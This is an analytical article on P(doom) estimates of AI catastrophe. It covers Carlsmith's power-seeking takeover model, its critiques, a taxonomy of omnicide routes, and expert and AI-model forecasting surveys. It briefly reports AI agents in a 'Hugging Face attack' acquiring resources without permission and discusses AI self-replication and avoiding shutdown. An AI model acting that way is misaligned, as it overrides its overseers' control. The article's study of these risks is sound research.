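Dario Amodei gave his best-known estimate at a conference in Washington in September 2025, when an interviewer asked for his P(doom). He said that he hated the term, then put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) explained that the question was specifically about AI destroying humanity, which is much narrower than his answer. Windows Central went further and described the figure as a 25% chance of "AI dooming us all". Amodei may well have counted extinction as one way for things to go really badly, but he did not say how much of the 25% it accounts for.

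Evan Hubinger of Anthropic was more precise in September 2026, specifying an outcome and a deadline and making clear that the estimate was his own. According to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026), he wrote that AI could kill all humans and that "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". On PBS, the journalist Amrith Ramkumar relayed this as "We think there's a more than 10 percent chance", which makes the estimate sound like the company's. Hubinger had used "we" only for the belief that AI could kill everyone.

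His deadline is also easy to misquote. "Within the next decade", counted from September 2026, runs to 2036, but "this decade" or "by 2030" leaves only about four years. If the risk were spread evenly, a 10% chance over ten years would be about 4% over four, so giving 10% for the shorter period more than doubles the claim. The even spread is only an illustration, because someone who expects superintelligence in 2033 would put most of the risk after that.

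Headlines usually have room for only one number. The headline of TechRadar's 2023 article *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* gave a 50% chance of doom, from a podcast interview with Christiano. The article also quoted his "10-20% chance of AI takeover", with many or most humans dead. The 50% figure covered a broader category of disaster, but readers who saw only the headline probably pictured the deadlier outcome.

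### Carlsmith's calculation

One way to produce a P(doom) is to break a catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is the most careful early example, written while Carlsmith worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The report specifies most of the details that other estimates leave open. It estimates the probability, by 2070, of an existential catastrophe in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have.

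These systems have to outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They also have to make plans and understand how gaining power over people would help those plans. The table gives Carlsmith's probability for each premise and the running product, then repeats the calculation with higher probabilities chosen for comparison.

| Premise, assuming all the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Product so far | Higher inputs | Product so far |
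| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 60% | 43.2% |
| Some of them seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 80% | 34.6% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 60% | 20.7% |
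| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 95% | 19.7% |

Each percentage is conditional, meaning it assumes the earlier premises have come true. The 40% for humanity losing power is Carlsmith's probability of an AI takeover once AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, which he compares to about six Hurricane Katrinas, rather than his overall probability of a takeover. He thought the world might still respond effectively at that point, but that this was far from certain.

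Carlsmith gave the alignment premise only 40% because training hard against visible power-seeking might remove much of it, and because companies would have reasons not to release a system they couldn't trust. He gave the incentives premise 80% because collections of narrow tools might do the work that seems to need a planner. That doubt looks weaker now that companies sell agents that carry out long projects. Someone who treated the first two premises as certain and kept his other numbers would get just under 10%.

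The higher inputs raise no premise's probability by more than 20 percentage points, yet the total nearly quadruples. A reader could find either column reasonable. Carlsmith ran a similar check with his own low and high values and got totals from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and he warned readers to treat the numbers as tentative. He would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking disasters that didn't fit his premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without restating the six numbers behind it.

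Reviewers of the report assigned their own probabilities to the same premises. David Thorstad, the philosopher who doubts that power-seeking theorems show very much, arrived at 0.00002%. Most of the gap between his estimate and Carlsmith's comes from the 0.1% he gave the alignment premise and the 0.5% he gave the step from serious damage to permanent disempowerment. Comparing their answers premise by premise shows where they disagree, which "5%" and "nearly zero" alone would not, though the method did not bring them any closer to agreement.

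### Does multiplying make the risk look too small?

Yudkowsky thinks this method usually misleads. His example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall. After Trump had passed four stages, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two, while prediction markets put it at 74%.

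According to Yudkowsky, people who multiply the probabilities of successive stages tend to make three mistakes. They estimate the later stages without fully imagining a world in which the earlier ones have happened. They overlook other ways of reaching the same outcome. They also prefer moderate probabilities, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages.

A made-up case illustrates the mistake about later stages. Suppose a disaster requires three failures, and the people in charge are equally likely to be careless or careful. Each failure has a 90% chance if they are careless and a 10% chance if they are careful. Taken alone, each failure has a 50% chance, and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 gives 12.5%. The right answer is 36.5%, because once one failure has happened, the people in charge are probably careless. The second failure then has an 82% chance, and if it happens too, the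 third has an 89% chance.

Nate Soares of MIRI made this complaint about Carlsmith's estimate in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He argued that if a person tries to sound reasonably uncertain about each of six steps, the total will tend towards one in 64, or about 1.5%. With three steps, it will tend towards one in eight. Carlsmith's 5% is between the two, and Soares suspected that it came from the form of the argument. When he tried the exercise himself, he got 77% with three steps and 69% with six, which he took as a sign that he, too, was underestimating the later steps. Another reviewer, Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, gave six probabilities that multiply to about 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%.

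The multiplication itself is valid. The chance that several things all happen is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. Every extra requirement that might not be met lowers the total, and people often forget this when a story is vivid. A detailed account of how AI kills everyone may seem more believable than a bare statement that it will, although each added detail makes that particular account less likely. Jeff Kaufman, whose cryonics estimate Yudkowsky had cited as an egregious case, replied that his probabilities were conditional and that he knew of no other route worth counting. He wanted to see more examples of the method failing before anyone called it a fallacy, and a single election is weak evidence.

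Carlsmith similarly argued in his replies to Soares that an argument should be split into the number of steps it really has. Some claims do require several separate things to happen, such as a prediction that you will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. But if something like general incompetence would cause several steps at once, it should be a premise of its own. Carlsmith had also tried a three-step version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again came to about 5%. This agreement supports his estimate less than it seems to, because he had deliberately kept his answers consistent.

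Soares prefers to start by estimating the chance of survival. As an illustration, he suggested that to survive to 2070, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. Multiplying moderate probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith answered that humanity might not need all three, since it could survive with less time or with mediocre researchers. This is Yudkowsky's objection about overlooked routes, applied in favour of optimism.

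Soares's *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022) gives a much longer list of things that have to go right. For example, researchers have to spot every lethal problem in time, and the organisation that builds the system has to tell real solutions from fake ones under pressure. He puts ruin from misalignment above 90% within our lifetimes. He accepts that the items are correlated, so adding more can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about human competence. But he thinks the response to COVID shows how little competence there is. Most of his confidence therefore comes from that one judgement, and the length of the list adds less than it seems to. A commenter called titotal pointed out that Soares also assumed an early rogue AI would win, which Carlsmith had given only a 40% chance.

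Neither side can settle this by presenting the argument as a chain of requirements or a list of alternatives. If the steps share a hidden cause but are treated as independent, the estimate comes out too low for a chain and too high for a list. In the made-up case above, if any one of the three failures were enough to cause the disaster, treating them as independent would give 87.5%, but the right answer is 63.5%.

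### Listing the routes

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the computer scientist Andrew Critch and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, is the fullest attempt to list alternatives. Omnicide means the killing of all or almost all humans. Critch and Tsimerman wanted to answer people who hear a warning about extinction and ask "But how?"

They begin by asking whether anyone intended to kill. In their example of unintentional omnicide, machines come to dominate the economy and politics, solar panels gradually replace farmland because they are more profitable, and most people starve. If someone did intend to kill, it may be a state, an institution, an individual or small group, or an AI system. The state example is a war in which drones retaliate automatically whenever an enemy crosses a line, and each response provokes a larger one. In the institutional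 example, a robotics company at war with governments releases a pathogen and tries to use its private vaccine as a bargaining chip. The individuals are terrorists who rehearse their attack in a simulated world until it works. AI systems themselves decide to destroy humanity only in the last example.

A scenario that fits several categories goes only into the earliest one, so someone could estimate the five chances separately and add them. Critch and Tsimerman give no probabilities, but their list is useful for finding gaps in other people's estimates. Carlsmith left out disasters in which AI helps the wrong people, so most of the state, company and terrorist cases fall outside his 5%. Christiano's 9% for mass death without a takeover covers some of them. Carlsmith also counts a future in which everyone survives but AI systems hold all the power, which Critch and Tsimerman exclude because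 nobody has been killed.

Dividing a risk into routes can easily make it seem larger, though the risk itself is unchanged. A person who gives every route a modest 5% will reach 25% with five routes and 50% with ten. This is the reverse of the bias Yudkowsky described, and a motivated pessimist could exploit it by adding routes, just as a motivated sceptic can add stages. The individual stories are also much less likely than the categories they illustrate. In one, a social-media AI sends a robot with a bag of cash to bribe an employee, and the plausibility of that bribe is a poor basis for estimating the chance of a hostile AI.

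### An amateur's revision

Liam Robins, a blogger in Washington, published a P(doom) of 3.38% in 2025 and 17.42% about a year later. The second article, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026), gives enough detail to show where the increase came from.

Robins started from the "Doom Train", a list of 11 claims that would each be a reason not to expect doom, compiled by *Doom Debates* podcast host Liron Shapira. They include "AGI isn't coming soon" and "Intelligence yields moral goodness". Robins estimated how likely most of them were to be true and combined the answers into what he calls his inside view, the result of his own reasoning before he allows for other people's opinions. During the year, he cut his estimate of the chance that AGI isn't coming soon from 15% to 5%. He also halved his estimate of the chance that intelligence brings goodness, to 15%, partly because AI agents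 had taken actions that they themselves described as wrong. But he became more hopeful that people could catch and stop a misaligned system, because AI incidents had been happening gradually and had drawn attention. His inside view rose from 37.5% to 42.22%.

That is less than five points, while his published number grew fivefold. In 2025 he had cut the inside view by more than a factor of ten, for three reasons: past predictions of the end of the world had failed, superforecasters expected little danger, and AI developers and officials seemed unworried. By 2026 he considered two of these reasons mistaken. He decided that AI experts' warnings had little in common with religious prophecies, and that developers might see a danger and carry on regardless, because of competition or because they thought the benefits worth it. He kept only the superforecasters, and gave their median of 0.88% a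 weight of 60%:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

Applying this formula to his old inside view would have given about 15.5%, so roughly 12 of the 14 points by which his P(doom) rose came from the change of method. Robins acknowledges this and calls the 60% weight largely arbitrary. A weight of 80% would have given about 9%, and 40% about 26%.

The two numbers in his formula measure slightly different things. The superforecasters' figure is for an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, a less severe outcome than extinction. Robins also mentions that he could have averaged on a logarithmic scale, which would have changed his result more than any of his revised opinions about AI did. A common method is to convert each probability into odds and average the logarithms of the odds, which gives small probabilities much more influence. With the same two estimates and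 the same 60% weight, his P(doom) would have been about 5%.

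## What do surveys and forecasting studies find?

Robins's estimate depended heavily on whose judgement he relied on. He gave 60% of the weight to superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accuracy on questions that resolve within about two years. If he had given that weight to attendees of a 2026 summit on existential risk, whose median answer was 25%, the same formula would have produced about 32% rather than 17.42%. Across the main studies, median estimates for this century run from about 0.1% to 25%. The respondents disagree about AI, but they also answered different questions, and organisers invited some of them because of what they already believed.

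The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make better forecasts, ran most of the studies. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has 339 members from industry, academia and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of the panel's ninth round of questions, which covered catastrophic risk. In September 2026 the institute also began asking AI models for forecasts, in a project called the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) (*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026). It had earlier run a forecasting tournament in 2022 and an "adversarial collaboration" in 2023, in which people who disagreed about AI worked together to find out why. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveys researchers who publish at the main AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors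 on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of its 2023 survey.

| Who answered | How many | When | Outcome and deadline | Median (mean) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI models in AIRO | 4 | 10 September 2026 | AI causes a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people, by 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.47% / 6% / 12.3% |
| LEAP experts | Panel of 339 | May–June 2026 | AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people, by 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.3% / 2% / 5% |
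| LEAP experts, assuming slow AI progress | Same panel | May–June 2026 | Same | 0.08% / 1% / 2% |
| LEAP experts, assuming rapid AI progress | Same panel | May–June 2026 | Same | 1% / 5% / 10% |
| Attendees of the Summit on Existential Security | 59 | February 2026 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause, before 2100 | 25% (34%) |
| AI researchers | 1,321 | October 2023 | AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, no deadline | 5% (16.2%) |
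| AI researchers | 661 | October 2023 | Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same, no deadline | 10% (19.4%) |
| AI researchers | 655 | October 2023 | AI advances cause the same within 100 years | 5% (14.4%) |
| Concerned side of the collaboration | 11 | April–May 2023 | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 25% at the start, 20% at the end |
| Sceptical side of the collaboration | 11 | April–May 2023 | Same | 0.10% at the start, 0.12% at the end |
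| AI specialists in the tournament | Some of 89 experts | June–October 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 80 | June–October 2022 | Same | 0.38% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of people give very high answers. If five researchers answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65%, their median would be 5% and their mean 16.2%, the same as the figures for the broadest of the three questions put to AI researchers. A journalist could truthfully report either number. The median is a better guide to what a typical respondent thinks, but it doesn't show how many people are very worried.

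### What the expert panel expects

LEAP's members considered a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population (over 800 million people) within five years. This definition only partly overlaps with existential catastrophe, because it includes disasters from which humanity would recover and excludes a takeover in which most people survive.

The panel also gave forecasts under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The median expert's estimate for 2030 is more than twelve times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one, and the estimate for 2050 is five times as high. Two people who agree about how dangerous a given AI system would be can therefore have very different P(doom)s because one of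 them expects it sooner.

The panel answered before the Hugging Face attack in July and an AI model's solution of a Millennium Prize problem in September, so its members might now think the slow scenario less likely. But different expectations about the speed of progress can't explain all of the disagreement between groups. Even assuming rapid progress, the median expert put the risk by 2100 at 10%, well below the summit's 25%.

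In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and prompt protective rules, though most of them expect smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Members of the public gave 35%. The median superforecaster gave 70%, even though superforecasters usually give the lowest estimates of extinction.

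Estimates depend heavily on the threshold for catastrophe. In late 2025, other researchers asked 272 AI experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. According to the University of Queensland (2026), the experts thought that 18 of the 24 were more than 10% likely to have catastrophic results if nobody acted to reduce them, and that five would stay above 10% even with practical precautions. These figures are far higher than LEAP's 0.3% by 2030, but here "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. Fraud alone might reach the financial threshold. LEAP's median expert expects cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 even if AI progress is slow, though AI would cause only part of that.

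### Forecasts by AI models

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) collects new forecasts from AI models every week. Each model searches the web, chooses what to read, and submits its probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. The headline figure is the median of four models' forecasts. In September, the models were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.

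The models' forecast was close to that of LEAP's experts for the period to 2030, but three times as high for 2050, at a median of 6%. The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Because the median is the average of the middle two forecasts, both of those must have been at least 4.5%, which makes Opus 5 the outlier. Replacing a single model could have changed the median noticeably.

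The institute's main reason for taking these forecasts seriously is that in July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting accuracy. A high score is good evidence of skill on questions that are resolved soon enough to score, but weaker evidence of skill at forecasting a catastrophe in 2050 or 2100, whether the forecaster is a model or a person. The four models also come from only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and were trained largely on human writing, including arguments about AI risk. They may also find the expert surveys when they search the web. Agreement between the models and the experts would therefore not be independent confirmation.

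When the Forecasting Research Institute announced AIRO, it contrasted the experts' estimate of 2% by 2050 with a 25% chance of human extinction that it attributed to Dario Amodei. Amodei's figure also covered other bad outcomes, so the comparison exaggerates how much he and the experts disagree about extinction.

### Surveys of people who are already worried

The Summit on Existential Security is a small, invitation-only event for leading figures in the field. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and half between 14% and 50%. The organisers warned that people who work on existential risk have mostly already decided that it deserves their attention. The median shows how worried these specialists are, but it can't show that a neutral person who studied the subject would agree.

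The summit's question did not mention AI, and respondents read it in different ways. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another attributed most of the risk to nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher figures, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), so expected dates accounted for only about 6% of the variation in answers.

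*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean risk estimate of 50.5% among people surveyed before a public event at Harvard. They answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey, in which the mean among AI researchers had been 16.2%. The surveys are not directly comparable, because the Harvard question asked people to choose a range rather than a number, specified that AI development would be "unimpeded", and came after two more years of AI progress. Still, people who choose to attend an event about extinction are probably more worried about it than most.

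Even surveys of the same small community can give different results. In 2021, two groups of researchers separately surveyed people at AI safety organisations. One found a median estimate of 30% for the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted. The other found a median of 10% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI in any way. The second figure should have been higher, because it also covered misuse.

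There are two likely reasons for this. MIRI employees made up 5 of the 27 people who named an employer in the first survey, but only 1 of 43 in the second. The MIRI employees' mean was 80%, while people who named other employers averaged about 28%. The second survey also offered a list of answers, with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have led people to think a low answer was normal.

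### How wording changed AI researchers' answers

AI Impacts tried to reach researchers who had no special interest in AI risk. In October 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at any of six leading AI venues the year before, and offered most of them $50. The invitation described the topic vaguely as the future of AI progress. Of those it reached, 2,778 people (15%) took part. Each received one of three versions of the extinction question, chosen at random.

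The researchers who were asked about extinction or disempowerment from losing control of advanced AI gave a median of 10%, while those who were asked about AI causing either outcome in any way gave 5%. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause those outcomes and can't be more likely than all the ways together. The means differed by about three points, more than chance would normally produce with samples of this size. Naming a mechanism probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

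The 100-year deadline had little effect on the estimates. The median stayed at 5%, and the mean was about two points lower than for the question with no deadline. Either the researchers expected nearly all of the danger to come within a century, or many of them paid little attention to the deadline.

Questions about dates produced a much larger discrepancy. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every occupation instead, the forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain except by the wording.

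How a question is asked can greatly change people's estimates of extinction risk. When researchers asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. Another group first saw examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was about 1 in 15 million. Katja Grace, AI Impacts' lead researcher, doubts that this undermines the survey of AI researchers. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she argues that someone who meant one in a million but felt obliged to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. This is a good answer to the idea that people were rounding up, but percentages may still encourage people to think in terms of 5% or 10%.

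### Did worried researchers answer more often?

Some critics think the AI Impacts survey attracted people already concerned about AI. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions because he thought many of them assumed a doomer's perspective. If other sceptics also declined, the results would overstate researchers' concern.

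Grace's best evidence against this is that respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. Only about 10% of respondents called the subject a particular interest, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit partway in protest. She thinks some sceptics refused to take part and some safety researchers were especially keen to, but that both groups were too small to move the median.

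This makes it unlikely that a few activists produced the 5%. It doesn't show what the 85% who didn't take part believe, and answers from people who have barely considered the question may not mean much. Still, the result refutes the claim, common before these surveys, that nobody who works on AI takes extinction seriously.

It is also compatible with the 2024 survey in which only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their biggest worry, because researchers have other serious worries about AI. In the AI Impacts survey, for example, 86% thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years.

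These figures are now three years old, and researchers may have become more cautious since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a November 2026 survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, about 35% of AI Impacts' respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% preferred faster progress. The questions were different, so the change in opinion may be smaller than it looks.

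*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, only 21% of whom had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that the paperclip argument depends on. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to learn the arguments, and a survey taken at one moment can't show which. Either way, many experts who dismiss the risk have never come across the main argument for it. Still, 78% of the sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so most experts held this view without having heard of instrumental convergence.

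### The 2022 tournament and its track record

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, who spent months making forecasts, explaining them and trying to persuade one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few changed their minds, even though the tournament offered money for being persuasive. The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%.

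People often repeat these as figures for AI. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, did so in a podcast interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), after describing them correctly earlier in the conversation. For AI alone, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The AI specialists put the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people by 2100 at 12%, and the superforecasters put it at about 2%.

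Selection affected the tournament as well. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Just over half of the experts dropped out, while only 19% of the superforecasters did, and the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risk. This may help explain why the tournament's AI specialists were more pessimistic in 2022 than LEAP's much broader panel was in 2026, even though AI had advanced greatly in between.

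Superforecasters might still deserve more trust because of their track record. The tournament's shorter-range questions could test this, and 38 of them had been resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but that both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts.

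| What AI achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observed score on MATH, a set of competition maths problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Observed score on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Observed score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

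Language models improved faster than expected, which helped with all four results, so it is fairer to count them as closer to one large surprise than to four independent tests. The experts gave that surprise two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did, which is real but modest evidence in the experts' favour. If the four tests were independent, the experts' probability for the combined result would have been about 65 times as high as the superforecasters'.

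AI researchers have made similar mistakes. In 2023 the AI Impacts respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, but an AI model did so in three. Some people worried about AI have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group in which three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome. The group's median forecasts for 2025 were mostly accurate on tests related to AI research, so concern about doom does not seem to have made them overestimate how fast AI would improve.

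None of this shows who is right about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between a person's accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions and their estimate of long-term risk. Individual forecasters also did no better than two very simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. People who underestimated the speed of AI progress have a reason to raise their P(doom) if, like LEAP's experts, they think faster progress is more dangerous. But they could still reasonably believe that people would keep control of very capable systems.

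### What eleven sceptics and eleven concerned experts disagreed about

The tournament left open whether the two sides had simply failed to understand each other. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the 2023 collaboration, for which the institute chose people who disagreed strongly. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other effective altruists suggested the 11 concerned experts. The figures in the table therefore describe two opposed groups, and averaging them would not give a sound estimate of what experts think.

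The sceptics and the concerned participants spent eight weeks reading, discussing and making forecasts. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. By the end each side could summarise the other's arguments well, but the gap between their estimates had narrowed only from about 25 percentage points to 20, so misunderstanding was not the main reason they disagreed. Many participants said that the project's arguments were not what had changed their estimates.

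Rosenberg and colleagues had hoped that the disagreement came from different expectations about the next few years, which events would settle. They looked for "cruxes", questions with answers by 2030 that would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would make both sides more worried, and the sceptics would raise their estimate from about 0.1% to 1%. But the sceptics gave this only about a 1% chance, so they did not expect to change their minds. On average, participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides.

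The attack on Hugging Face partly fits this description, because the agents acquired resources without permission. But they hardly tried to avoid being shut down, so a sceptic could fairly say the question is still open.

Longer-term expectations explained much more. The two groups gave almost the same chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100 (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned). They also roughly agreed on the chance that AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or extremely low well-being within the next thousand years (30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned).

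The two groups disagreed mostly about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Many sceptics therefore thought AI was dangerous but that humanity had centuries to prepare, so a P(doom) estimate that only covers the years to 2100 greatly understates their concern. Sceptics also thought killing everyone would remain hard even for an advanced AI, and they had more faith than the concerned group in society's ability to respond.

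The two groups' expectations reflected different habits of thought. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly. They distrusted long chains of reasoning about the future and wanted evidence of AI systems actually doing dangerous things. The concerned participants started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived, and were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments. Both sides could cite history, which is one reason more discussion did so little to bring them together. One of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

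## Is a P(doom) number worth stating?

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and some critics objected more to the number than to the warning. Even Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the risk at 10–20%, told CNN that anyone who estimates a probability like that "is really just making a wild guess", as Axios reported. Whether such a guess is worth stating depends on how people want to use it. For some decisions it hardly matters whether the guess is 1% or 20%, but for others a few percentage points would change the answer.

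### No past cases and no feedback

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, of Princeton, argue in detail against basing government policy on these numbers in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They say that a state that restricts what people may do owes them a justification, and that a probability with no method behind it doesn't provide one. They don't object to forecasting as an academic activity or to companies using forecasts privately.

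Some critics argue that no available method can produce a reliable P(doom). An insurer can estimate a driver's risk by counting past accidents among similar drivers, but AI extinction has no similar cases. People have tried substitutes, such as the extinction of other animals or the industrial revolution, but these provide no evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Scientists can sometimes calculate a risk from theory instead, as they do for asteroids. They can extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to large ones, and use data from nuclear tests to work out how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of technology and politics from which to calculate the risk of AI extinction.

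That leaves the forecaster's track record, but Narayanan and Kapoor identify a statistical problem with relying on it. In their example, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. For a one-in-a-million event, that forecaster's estimate is too high by a factor of 10,000. Because such events almost never happen, the mistake barely affects the forecaster's average score. Telling the two apart with confidence would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another.

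This is right about average scores, but an easier check is to look only at the events to which the second forecaster gave 1%. If 300 independent events each had a 1% chance, there would be only about a 5% chance that none of them happened. A few hundred cases would therefore be enough to identify a forecaster who says 1% but should say one in a million. Researchers could collect that many cases for floods or bank failures but not for extinction, so the statistical problem is still the lack of past cases.

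Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. They think a high P(doom) has become a way to show commitment in the AI safety community. Under some scoring rules, the penalty for giving 0% to something that then happens is unlimited, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose the top of their range. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge reasons for underestimating too, but set these aside because they think the burden of proof should fall on people who want to restrict others' freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it isn't evidence about whether the estimates are too high or too low.

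### How a percentage sounds

In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026), Jake Gold, an engineer who builds AI infrastructure, argues that most people who hear "10%" from Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, will assume it is an expert estimate. Epidemiologists who made forecasts about COVID could draw on earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology, but Hubinger had nothing like that. Gold accepts that private probabilities can help people compare and update their beliefs, and he thinks AI's dangers deserve public warnings, but he wants those warnings to leave out the percentages.

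In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) calls P(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and says that its credibility has to rest on the speaker's reputation instead of data. She adds that averaging many hunches produces only another hunch. Averaging helps when people make different mistakes but not when they all make the same one, and nobody can tell which is the case here. Her article also misreports Hubinger's estimate, giving its deadline as 2030 instead of 2036.

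Bryan Cantrill, a software engineer, argues more broadly in a post quoted by Willison (2026) that experts "implicitly hold the public's trust" and should be most careful when they raise an alarm. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation prompted Hubinger's statement, had mentioned extinction-level bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure, but is not an expert on either. Removing the percentage, as Gold recommends, would not solve this problem. Cantrill wants biologists to say whether the bioweapon story is plausible, which seems more useful.

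Hinton doesn't defend his figure as precise. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had complained that the figure did not become scientific just because a scientist had said it. According to *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Hinton replied that he wanted to convey that the risk was serious, not to make a prediction. He said nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of rolling over. But 5%, 30% or the word "serious" would have conveyed that just as well. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the 2023 extinction statement but admire its bluntness, because it raised the alarm without a number.

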